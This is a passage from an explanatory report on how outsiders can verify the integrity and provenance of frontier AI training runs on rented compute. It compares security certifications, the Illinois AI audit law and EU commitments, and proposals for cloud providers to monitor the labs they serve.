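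Those are the right subjects for a training cluster too, though Chainguard's announcement is marketing and gives little detail about how Coalfire tested them. A lab would be harder to assess because its job runs on another company's machines for a month, while Chainguard runs its builds in dedicated, short-lived environments. The assessor would have to examine the neocloud as well, or state plainly that the verdict assumes the neocloud can be trusted.

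A Level 3 verdict would not show how well the operator controls its own administrators. SLSA's *Future directions* describes a Platform Operations track that might cover this, but the track is still an early idea, so a lab can't claim a level in it.

### What ordinary security certificates cover

Providers usually offer more general certificates first. In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes the system that the auditor will test, so the verifier has to read that description before relying on the result. A neocloud's report might cover building access, staff accounts and repairs, which would help with the provider's half of the table above. It would normally leave out a Slurm controller that a bare-metal customer runs for itself. The lab's report could omit the training cluster, because a lab that sells a chatbot may have commissioned an audit of only the chatbot service.

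ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means that an auditor found a working process for identifying risks, assigning responsibility for them and reviewing the results. This is some evidence that the company is competent, but a verifier can't tell from it whether a researcher can alter a job record.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes an AI Controls Matrix that extends this kind of checklist to AI. It divides responsibility for the controls among parties including cloud providers and model developers. A lab and its neocloud could use this to find jobs that each had assumed the other was doing, such as checking the firmware on network cards. A completed matrix shows who is meant to do each job, but the verifier still needs evidence that they did it.

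Labs also publish accounts of how they protect their models. These tend to focus on theft of the weights. Some defences against theft also make tampering harder, but controls on copying the weights out of the cluster won't stop an administrator from changing them in place.

| Evidence | Whom it covers | Does it cover job state and provenance signing? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The company that commissioned it | Only if the audited system includes the scheduler and signing service |
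| ISO 27001 certificate | The certified part of one company | General security management; the certificate alone doesn't establish either |
| AI Controls Matrix | Each party, for its own controls | Only as far as the answers deal with the scheduler and signing service, and someone checks them |
| Lab's own security report | The lab | Only if the lab chooses to include them |
| Outside assessment against SLSA Level 3 | The build platform, with the provider if the assessor includes it | Yes, though not how well the operator controls its administrators |

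For the 256-node run, an outsider could sensibly combine a SLSA assessment of the lab's platform with a SOC 2 report on the data centre that holds the nodes. The dates matter because a SOC 2 report whose period ended in March does not cover a run in June.

### What the law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also impose transparency duties on developers. Neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

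Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for compliance. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with one section, on "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. The difference matters little for training records, because the audit covers the framework under both descriptions, and a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If a lab promised signed provenance in its framework, the auditor would have to check it, but a lab could probably avoid that check by leaving provenance out.

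The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the developer's framework to address how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This would cover an engineer who secretly altered a checkpoint on day 12. But if the lab's management ordered the change and then falsified the record, the modification would arguably be authorized, and the clause wouldn't cover it.

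The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its audit requirement applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The example run would probably be too small to be covered. Even if each of its 2,048 GPUs performed 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 days without a pause, the total would be about 2.7 × 10²⁵, roughly a quarter of the threshold.

Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor can charge for the work, but the payment can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law. The auditor must also get access to whatever is reasonably necessary, according to McDermott. Because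 the duties fall on the developer, there could still be a gap when the cluster is rented. The lab can hand over its own logs but may not have the neocloud's records of which technician opened which rack.

The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. This period is much longer than a cluster would normally keep detailed job records, so the report could outlast the evidence behind it. A lab that wants later auditors to be able to recheck a model should keep the job history and signed provenance for just as long.

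Whistleblower protection may be more useful than the audit when a lab falsifies its own records, since management would need engineers to help. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. The act also forbids retaliation against covered employees who disclose violations of it. To be protected, an engineer told to alter a job record would have to connect the order to such a violation, perhaps by showing that the lab had broken its published framework.

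The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to record-keeping. Under its transparency chapter, signatories commit to protecting their model documentation from unintended alterations, which covers accidents better than fraud. The commitment applies to the company that provides the model, regardless of who owns the machines.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, as are Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Unlike an annual auditor, an embedded evaluator could watch a run while it happens. But the arrangement's value for verifying training records would depend on whether she could read the scheduler's logs and the signing service's records without asking the people who administer them.

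The three state laws impose duties on developers, so a neocloud that only rents out machines has no duties under them. A company such as Google, which both develops models and rents out computers, can have duties as a developer without having any for the computers it rents to others.

### Cloud providers as checkers of the labs

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies that supply computing power should help governments check what AI developers do with it, much as banks already verify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and airlines check passengers' identities. Relatively few companies can supply the huge clusters that frontier training needs, so a regulator could learn about many developers from a small number of providers.

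Under the proposal, providers would secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers say, and cut off customers who break the rules. For verification, a provider would first list the hardware configurations that could efficiently train a frontier model. A customer that wanted one would identify itself and declare what it planned to run. The provider would then compare the declaration with data such as power use and network traffic, and investigate if they didn't match.

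Providers already have much of this data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often collected such measurements to improve their services. Billing records alone can put an upper limit on the amount of computation in a run. In the example, the neocloud could repeat the calculation above and confirm that the lab's 256 nodes could not have performed 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, whatever the lab was training. It couldn't rule out that the lab had also used another provider's machines.

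Finding out what kind of work a customer is doing is harder. Using a public dataset of more than 3,000 GPU jobs, researchers trained classifiers to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that such results may not carry over to frontier clusters, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few hardware configurations. Even 95% accuracy might be too low, since a provider that checked 1,000 large jobs a year would misclassify 50, and each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator or a missed training run.

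A customer might also disguise its work. It could use a less efficient algorithm to change the pattern of power and traffic, but the wasted computing would be expensive on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. It could also split the run among several providers so that none of them saw enough to report. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold were just above the current generation, a lab would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. That argument is weaker for a model only slightly over the threshold. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would need just two providers, each seeing 7.5 × 10²⁵. Providers would have to share information to notice a split run, and Heim and colleagues accept that this raises problems of commercial secrecy and competition law.

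The bigger limit for someone verifying provenance is that the provider normally can't see the code or data. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to give providers that access. They suggest confidential computing instead, which would make the provider only one possible recipient of the evidence the hardware produces.

Confidentiality would be a concern even without access to code. A competitor can infer from the timing and size of a run when to expect a new model, and some providers are competitors, such as Google, which rents computers to Anthropic while developing its own models. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep most records to themselves and report only when the law requires it or they have good reason to suspect a violation. They also point out that the scheme would cover a few large companies, so it raises fewer privacy problems than monitoring every cloud customer.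 These points address the worry that governments will collect everybody's data better than the worry that a rival will learn a lab's plans. Protecting against a rival would require a barrier between the provider's staff who check customers and those who build models.

The most serious objection is that the operator may have close financial ties to the lab, as Microsoft does to OpenAI and Amazon does to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues say that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit when the lab advances quickly. Illinois would not let an auditor hold a financial interest in the developer it audits, a standard that would rule out Amazon as Anthropic's auditor.

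A provider with no investment in the lab can still depend on the lab's business. Nebius could lose a large customer if it honestly reported something suspicious in a run that Reflection had launched on its GPUs. A small neocloud that relied on one lab could lose most of its income.

Heim and colleagues want regulators to oversee the providers too, with spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences. They also suggest rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers, and limits on the partnerships that create the strongest reasons to collude. These measures would take years to put in place, and strict limits on investment could cut labs off from the companies most able to pay for their clusters.

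To reduce this problem, a verifier should ask the provider only for specific facts, such as how many nodes it rented out and when, and let somebody without a stake in the lab judge whether the lab complied with its duties. The provider's bills, power records and repair logs exist for other purposes, and an inspector can compare them with one another. To lie convincingly about the example run, the neocloud would have to falsify all of them for a month and keep its accountants and technicians quiet. A vague assurance that the lab had complied would be much easier to give dishonestly.

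The legal basis for the proposal has weakened since 2024. Heim and colleagues built their American case study on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which called for providers to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A lab and its provider can still agree to most of the same checks by contract, but a lab that wants to hide something would have no reason to do so.

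None of this helps when a lab owns its data centre, because there is no separate provider to question. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators may then have to inspect the site directly.
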